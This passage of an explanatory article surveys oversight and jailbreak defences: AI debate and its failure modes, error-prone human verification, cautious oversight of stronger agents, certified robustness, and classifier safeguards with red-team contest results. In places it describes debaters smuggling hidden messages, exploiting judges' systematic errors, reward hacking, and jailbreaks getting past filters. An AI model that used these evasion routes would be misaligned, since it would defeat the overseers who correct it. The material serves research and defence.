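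Their filter instead calculates the workload limits from a simulation of the pilot flying alone, and switching off the assistance always satisfies its conditions. In simulations of an F-16, the filter kept the limits from drifting under four severe kinds of unsafe assistance. But the pilot is now the backup, so the proof assumes that the pilot is well trained and follows a known mathematical model. Protecting a person from a faulty machine therefore requires an assumption about how the person behaves, which filtering the person's commands does not.

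Finally, a filter prevents only the failures that someone has defined. A robot whose filter covers only walls and people may still drive through spilled coffee or under caution tape. Bajcsy describes a system that lets a person add such hazards by message, such as an instruction to avoid a taped-off area. An image-recognition program finds the area, and the robot recalculates its safe set. This works only if the person notices the hazard and the program recognizes it. The message must also arrive while the robot can still avoid the hazard, because otherwise the robot is already outside its new safe set.

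## Human judges who make mistakes

A reviewer who must approve 10,000 lines of machine-written code often can't tell whether the code is right, and couldn't have written it. If the reviewer's verdicts are also used to train the machine, each wrong approval trains it to produce more code with the same faults. Scalable oversight is the supervision of systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Most proposals for it break the judgement into pieces small enough for a person, so their guarantees depend on how well the person judges each piece.

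### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, answers Alaska while the other, Bob, answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

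The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with a theorem in which a fast computer program replaces the human judge. If both debaters play perfectly, this program can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

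The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, but Irving and colleagues ran an experiment with a weak judge, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance.

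Unlike this program, people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues argue that debate works once judges are good enough, but they leave open whether people are good enough.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A dishonest debater can also divide an easy question into hard ones, which is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a number x is prime, when it is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. Alice nevertheless divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute her, Bob has to say which range does, which amounts to factoring x, and no fast general method for that is publicly known.

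*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim further, and the debate continues until the remaining question is simple enough for the human judge. Alice gains if Bob's later estimates, or the judge's final verdict, differ from his earlier estimate in the direction she predicted. Otherwise she gains nothing or loses.

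In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a 90% chance of containing none. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without one. Bob's estimate for that range is then off by only ten percentage points, and if the range is split into ten again, his estimate for the part she picks next is probably off by only one. Alice therefore gains very little from a lie that nobody can locate.

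The theorem shows that in a debate with d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who can answer every question earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. A prover who answers only a share s of the questions correctly earns at most s/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error, against an estimator with somewhat more computing power. Training a prover to maximize its reward therefore favours correct answers, although the judge may still get individual debates wrong.

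ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to its parts. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε. For example, if two thirds of studies show that a drug works, changing the majority would require overturning a quarter of those, so ρ is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. With ρ = 4 and five levels, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. The computation the estimator needs also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

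An earlier version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly, and a 2026 revision corrected the definition. The revised proof still defines truth by human judgement, so a subclaim that the judge would wrongly approve counts as true.

### Two ways a check can fail

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a proof for a single language model that makes a claim and a person who questions it, and allows the person to make mistakes. Suppose the model proposes a conference schedule and claims that the schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement, for example that Lee's keynote and panel must not overlap, then picks one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

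Such a check can fail to expose a false claim in two ways. Even a check that the person carries out correctly passes a false claim with some probability q. If the schedule breaks one requirement out of 100, a random draw misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. The person may also carry out the check wrongly, for instance by misreading a time. If the person is correct with probability c, a false claim passes each check with a probability of at most

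1 − c(1 − q).

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by the reciprocal of this figure. The organizer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ and rejects it if any check fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that under this rule the organizer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the model outputs. A true claim must also pass every check, so its chance of acceptance falls as the number of checks grows.

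Suppose, for illustration, that a correct check passes a false claim half the time, and that the person carries out a tenth of checks wrongly. Adding the two rates gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the probability that a false claim passes one check, so it passes ten independent checks at most 0.6% of the time. The formula above gives 0.55 for one check and 0.25% for all ten. But if every mistake makes a true claim fail the check, a true claim fails at least one of the ten checks about 65% of the time.

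The organizer could instead accept a claim that passes enough of the checks. The table shows the results when slips are independent, and when the person gets every check wrong in a tenth of reviews and none in the rest:

| Rule for accepting | False claim accepted, independent slips | True claim rejected, independent slips | False claim accepted, shared slips | True claim rejected, shared slips |
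|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 checks pass | 0.25% | 65% | 10.1% | 10% |
| At least 8 of 10 pass | 10% | 7% | 14.9% | 10% |
| At least 16 of 20 pass | 1.9% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 10% |

If the person's slips are independent, using a threshold and more checks can make both errors small. This works only if true claims pass a check more often than false ones, which is guaranteed only when c is above 1/(2 − q). For that guarantee, the person must be right more than 67% of the time if q is 0.5, and more than 99% of the time for the schedule with one conflict in 100 requirements. Under the rule of Zhang and colleagues, an organizer who is right 90% of the time would need over 300 passed checks to limit false acceptance of that schedule to 5%, and a correct schedule would almost never pass them all.

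Smaller checks can help if people carry them out more reliably. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two tables of numbers (matrices). Redoing the whole multiplication exposes any error, but they assume that a person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, so the chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2%. A shorter test multiplies both sides by a random list of numbers and compares the results, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Five such tests lower the limit to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculated these figures from an assumed relation between effort, mental load and mistakes, without testing any people.

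### Errors shared across rounds

More checks don't help when the same mistake affects all of them. An organizer who has misunderstood the time zone will misread every entry, so a false claim gets through at least 10% of the time, however long the review lasts. If a false claim has passed ten checks, there is a 99% chance that the organizer made this kind of mistake. The errors are correlated, like those of the eleven advisers who learned from the same faulty handbook.

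The theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires the person to be correct with probability at least c in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, but it doesn't require the rounds to be independent. An average success rate of 90% over many people or reviews doesn't establish this per-round minimum. The model can also lower the rate on purpose, for example by giving accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

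Error rates also change with the difficulty of the question. In one simulation, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the verifier and questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 14.9% of false first answers and 66.9% of true ones. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32.1% of false first answers and 25.0% of true ones. A threshold tuned on the first set would have passed false answers more often than true ones on the second.

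### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on ten little-known subjects in science and technology. About half started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns each.

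Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group questioned a single adviser, or "consultant", who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. It was still wrong in 42% of cases after reading the debates, a high error rate for judges whose verdicts are supposed to train a machine.

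Judges' confidence was a partial guide to whether their verdicts were right. Participants who read debates as single judges or before a group discussion gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. A developer could therefore discard the less confident verdicts, but would need to collect more verdicts to replace them.

Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

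*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used debate to produce training labels and found clearer gains for some AI judges. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then labelled the solution correct or incorrect. The paper compared this with a version in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

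The labels improved in three of the five pairs of models, by 14 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. With a simpler prompt, one of these gains was only 7 points. The judges approved fewer incorrect solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before. Reducing mistaken approvals is more useful for training than reducing mistaken rejections, because approving an incorrect solution rewards its flaw. Further rebuttals after the first critique made no measurable difference.

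In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks its objections. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule.

The studies differ in what the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human debaters could quote from a story the judge hadn't read, and debate worked better than a single adviser. Carro and colleagues' AI judges probably already knew most of the relevant facts, so debaters could tell them little and might talk them out of a right answer. Elasky and colleagues' judges saw the whole problem, but the better critics could spot errors the judges had missed.

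They also differ in who chooses the answer to defend. A judge who always trusts a consultant with an assigned side is right half the time. If the machine gives its own best answer, judges may struggle to do better than trusting it. *Confirmation bias* tested 192 people on difficult questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time, and told them that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them read arguments for both answers before talking to the model. This improved their accuracy on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

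In the paper's second study, people checked the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also re-analyses an earlier experiment in which people using a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the earlier success may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise copying the chatbot. That strategy stops helping once the chatbot can correctly answer every question the person can.

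### Honest debaters who choose the framing

A judge who reaches the correct verdict may still be misled about other things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also suggests that its maintenance was neglected. Every statement may be true and the verdict correct, but the judge also forms an opinion about who is to blame, a question the debate didn't cover.

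In one model of a debate about a long computation, one debater reports the probability of the next step in each round, and the other can object if the report is too far off. The first debater can shift every report slightly in the direction of a hidden message. If the shift Δ is small enough, it hardly affects the debater's chance of winning. But over T rounds, the transcript reveals information about the hidden message at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the whole message has been revealed.

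This leak is slow. The theorem guarantees that a shift is harmless to the debater only if it is below about 0.04 percentage points, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million rounds. The result also measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a person would notice it or draw the wrong conclusion. The bridge is more worrying for human judges because a few well-chosen facts could be enough, but Holland and colleagues didn't test it on people.

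As a partial remedy, they let the opponent object to the average error over several recent rounds. Averaging tends to cancel random errors but leaves a steady shift. A window of 100 rounds exposes shifts about a tenth as large as a single round does. In their theorem, an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough steady shift wins less than 1% of the time. Checking the longer window takes the judge more work, and a debater who only selects favourable facts may have no numerical error to detect.

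### When debaters know the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge correctly recognizes every prime below a million but thinks that 91, which is 7 × 13, is also prime. A test on random numbers would almost certainly miss this error. Alice can claim that there are 78,499 primes, one too many, and at each split count the extra one in the half that contains 91. Bob correctly objects to that half every time, until only 91 is left. The judge then declares it prime, and Alice wins. A single error in a million numbers is enough for Alice to win every time, because she can choose a false claim that depends on it.

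Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem for debate, citing an essay by Irving. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work by Voudouris and others, who call exploiting such errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, debaters in one experiment learned during training to exploit a weaker AI judge, even though accuracy on mathematical problems rose. In another experiment, debate training led to less reward hacking (getting high scores without doing what the developers want) than ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback.

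Juries are one proposed remedy. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, debate raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise it further. In panels of seven copies of the same AI model, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, and those who were wrong switched to the right answer 8.6% of the time. With different models on the panel, these figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so the models alone may not explain the improvement. Juries don't help when all their members make the same mistake.

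Judges can also decline to decide. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that position. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had judges give probabilities, so they could express low confidence after a confusing debate. Both measures help when judges know they are unsure, but the judge in the prime number example has no doubts.

### Caution when the overseers are weak

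Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, don't ask weak overseers to decide which action is right. At each step, a strong machine scores its possible actions, which always include a cautious default such as doing nothing. Several weaker overseers, which can be people, programs or small models, also score them. An action's penalty is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and for the default. The system picks the action with the highest value of

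machine's score − λ × penalty,

where λ is the level of caution.

Suppose the machine scores a change to some software at 10 and the default at 0, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 4 in total. At λ = 2 the change is worth 10 − 2 × 4 = 2, so the system makes it. At λ = 3 the change is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, so the system chooses the default.

The system adjusts λ after every action, in the same way as the cut-offs in Noorani and colleagues' conversations. With a target failure rate of 5%, one failure raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. Suppose the step size is 1, λ starts at zero, and the system always chooses a harmless default once λ reaches 5. Then, even if an adversary chooses the situations, there are always fewer than six failures beyond 5% of the actions, which means at most 55 failures in 1,000 actions.

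In experiments on software repairs, weaker overseers used this method to restrain a stronger agent that was trying to cause harm. The failure rate stayed close to the target, as it did in text-based games where failures were ethical violations.

The guarantee limits how often failures happen but not how bad each one is, so it suits errors that people can undo. It also requires at least one overseer to score each harmful action differently from the default, because otherwise the penalty is zero at any level of caution. Above all, someone has to recognize a failure after it happens. A harmful action that looks safe even in hindsight lowers λ and makes the system less cautious.

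## Users who attack a deployed model

Someone who wants a chatbot to misbehave can send requests to the finished system until one works, without having to corrupt its training with false ratings. A jailbreak is any method of getting past a model's safeguards through such requests.

A low average error rate gives little protection against such a user, who needs only one request that the chatbot handles badly, just as the dishonest debater needed only one number that the judge got wrong.

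*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks that exploited rare weaknesses of this kind in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Researchers trained the attacking programs only to beat KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The attackers won more than 97% of their games against a version of KataGo that looked far enough ahead to play at a superhuman level. They still lost to human amateurs, because they had learned to reach positions that KataGo misjudged rather than to play Go well. Human experts copied the strategy, and in 2023 people used it to beat superhuman Go programs.

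Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs: extra training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none held against new attackers trained against the defended programs. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the old one, so the programs had learned to counter particular examples of the attack but not the attack in general. These weaknesses remained even though Go ought to be an easy game to defend, since every opponent a program meets in training is already trying to beat it.

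### What a certificate promises

A certificate is a proof that a system's prediction for a given input stays the same for every input within a stated distance, so no attacker can change the prediction while staying within that distance.

The most scalable way to get certificates is randomised smoothing, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025). Suppose a program has to recognize a stop sign in a photograph. It makes many copies of the photograph, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common answer. As *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) recounts, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to turn the share of copies that agree into a certificate. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the noisy copies (more than half) come out as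 "stop sign", the answer can't change within a distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, then R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, so an attacker could change one pixel by 0.58 or each of 10,000 pixels by 0.0058 without affecting the answer.

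The proof works because an attacker who alters the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the 1% of copies that the program gets wrong all lie in the direction of the shift. Even then, the program still labels at least 91% of the copies "stop sign" after a shift of 0.25, 63% after 0.5, and half after 0.58.

The program has to estimate p from a sample of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a distance of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the distance rises only to 0.95. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* reports that the method usually needs tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, which is impractical for a large model that takes seconds to answer. The paper adapts the method to models that answer questions about images,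 but its certificates cover changes to the image and not to the text.

### Why distance suits text badly

A tiny change in brightness doesn't turn a stop sign into something else, so nearby photographs should get the same label, but a small change to a text can reverse its meaning. "Which of these mushrooms are edible?" and "Which of these mushrooms are inedible?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers, while two requests for the same thing may not share a single word. A certificate that covers only small edits therefore misses most rewordings of a harmful request, and one that covers large edits would force the system to treat harmless requests as harmful. Certifying text is also technically harder because words are discrete symbols, so a little Gaussian noise can't be added to one.

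Some text certificates rely on deleting words instead. Suppose a filter makes many copies of a message, deletes each word in each copy with 90% probability, classifies what is left of each copy and follows the majority result. If an attacker has replaced r words, the filter deletes all the replacements from a copy with probability 0.9^r, and what is left is then the same as it would have been without the attack. The replacements can therefore reduce the share of copies that the filter flags by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If it flags 95% of the copies of a harmful message, it still flags at least 54%, a majority, after five replacements. After six, the minimum falls to 48% and the certificate no longer applies. *AdaptDel* (2025) develops this approach with a variable deletion rate. Other certificates, several of which *CluCERT* (2025) cites, cover a limited number of word substitutions or character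 edits.

SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each and goes with the majority result. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) calls SmoothLLM's certificate the first formal one against jailbreaks, but notes that it assumes an attack always fails once k or more characters change. In the paper's tests, attack success rates fell exponentially as more characters changed, but didn't reach zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after that many changes. With eleven copies and ε = 10%, the attack succeeds on a majority of copies at most 0.03% of the time. With ε = 30%, the figure is 7.8%, the same as for the eleven advisers with independent errors. Both versions of the guarantee cover only attacks that a few typos would disrupt.

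### The limits of a separate filter

Developers often place a filter in front of a model to reject harmful prompts. The filter has to use much less compute than the model, or it would double the compute needed for every answer. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter can catch every harmful prompt.

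Their main theorem applies to any program that writes a wide variety of innocent prompts. For each such program, there is a model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart, so any such filter must either let the harmful prompts through or reject the innocent ones as well.

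The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Locking a message in such a puzzle is quick, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that can't be sped up by using many computers. In the best-known version, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two primes. For example, if n is 7 × 11 = 77, starting with 2 and squaring ten times gives 16. The puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker can compute 2⁴ = 16 instead. When the primes are enormous and there are billions of squarings, only the maker has a practical way to skip them. In the theorem, the model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter does not.

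The theorem is conditional because nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist. Its detailed proof uses the 1996 version, which no publicly known method can break on an ordinary computer, though a large enough quantum computer would break it. Ball and colleagues separately discuss newer puzzles based on a version of Learning With Errors, a problem about solving equations that contain small random errors, which researchers hope will also resist quantum computers. Two further theorems need weaker assumptions and show that attacks can get past even slow filters, but in those attacks the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

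The theorem doesn't show that filters fail on the models people use. The model in the proof solves hidden puzzles and follows the instructions inside, which Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. But they argue that theoretical weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, as in 2016, when attackers stole over $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had once seemed far-fetched. This history is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it isn't evidence that ordinary models behave like the one in the proof. The theorem is also consistent with a filter catching most harmful prompts.

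It also leaves out filters that are as powerful as the model or can read its internal workings. Ball and colleagues object that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need supervision, and that a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker against a program that uses little compute and reads the model's internal signals.

Developers can also check the model's answers, which is easy when harm is easy to recognize. Ball and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for answers whose harm is hard to recognize, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. A filter for such answers can fail even if it runs for longer than the model. Other measures don't depend on recognizing a harmful prompt. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* discusses removing dangerous material from the training data and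 restricting who may use a model.

### What a clean test supports

Without a certificate, developers rely on testing. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts to break a model and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 0.1%, the chance that all 3,000 would fail would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.1%. If all n attempts fail, the bound is about 3/n.

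A failure rate of 0.1% may not be low enough. As with the mentor who slips 0.1% of the time, 1,000 independent tries give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. To show that this chance is no more than 5%, the developer would need about 58,000 test attempts without a safeguard failure.

Real attacks on models are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from public contests to break models, reports 4,508 participants and 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The average participant made over 1,200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, almost anyone that persistent would succeed, yet only 1,179 participants (26%) did. Success must depend heavily on who is attacking or how long they persist, so a thousand failures by beginners are weak evidence that an expert would fail.

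Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured how much expertise matters in jailbreaking. In July 2026, they tested four models with 1,000 jailbreaks that a computer assembled at random from known components and 500 that experts assembled from the same components. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five subjects, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

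| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the random tests alone would have supported a 95% upper bound of 2.7% on the jailbreak success rate. That bound is correct for random jailbreaks, but 46% of the expert-guided ones worked. For the two models that resisted the expert-guided jailbreaks, 500 failed attempts support a bound of about 0.6%, again only for jailbreaks of the kind those experts assembled. FAR.AI, the organization behind the test, warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that this result is "not a certificate of safety".

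Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The bound does not apply to these attacks, because each attempt depends on what earlier ones revealed and so no longer resembles the attempts in the test.

### Classifiers as safeguards

The best-documented defence of this kind is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not help with. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, which are used to train two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

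Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to get answers to ten dangerous questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten. One appeared to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) after a classifier had flagged the answer.

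This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A second version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In automated tests, fewer than 5% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% without the classifiers. However, the contestants spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype and never attacked this second version.

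The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), closes that gap with one classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. To save computing power, a simple probe first screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the more computationally demanding classifier. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses signals the model already computes internally. Since it uses the model's internals, the theorem of Ball and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

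Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four designs to get answers to eight target questions. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
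| One classifier for both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Internal probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Anthropic built the last design for production. In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, its only high-risk failure took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The design would refuse about 500 of every million ordinary conversations, whereas the 2025 prototype would have refused 440,000. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

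The fall in refusals and cost is clear, but the evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The last design failed once in 198,000 attempts and the first failed 13 times in 695,000, but if the two were equally robust and all attempts were alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 15% of the time. The rate per attempt also counts the unsuccessful attempts that came before a working jailbreak was found. Someone who already has one can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

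Results for the third design depended on who tested it. Contestants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the contest found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the first generation, the 2025 paper reported no universal jailbreak, while Anthropic's later summary mentions one from a bug bounty programme.

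A jailbreak may also make the model less useful to the attacker. In one test, two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%. Developers shouldn't count on this loss, though. Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers can probably find jailbreaks that reduce performance less, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

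### Recent results

Leading models are now harder to jailbreak, but people still manage it. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the security company 0DIN tried its collection of known jailbreaks on successive Anthropic models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release in June 2026. The Fable 5 test ended early when Anthropic suspended access, so 11 is a minimum. This result is consistent with the zero that Timm and colleagues found a month later, because they counted only universal jailbreaks, used a different collection and tested after Anthropic had time to make changes.

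Even experts can disagree about whether a jailbreak has occurred. When a researcher claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, Anthropic replied that the published examples didn't show a real failure of its core protections (VPN Central, *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*). A shared scale would help settle such disputes, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give the attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

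Among the 24 models in Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempted attack ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 231 attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra and about six against Nemotron. A model can achieve a low rate by refusing every request, so the rate means little without the rate of false refusals. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on both.

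Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to report it. A weakness may therefore stay open after someone has discovered it. Even when developers do fix one attack, the fix may not stop the next attack of the same kind, as the Go programs show.
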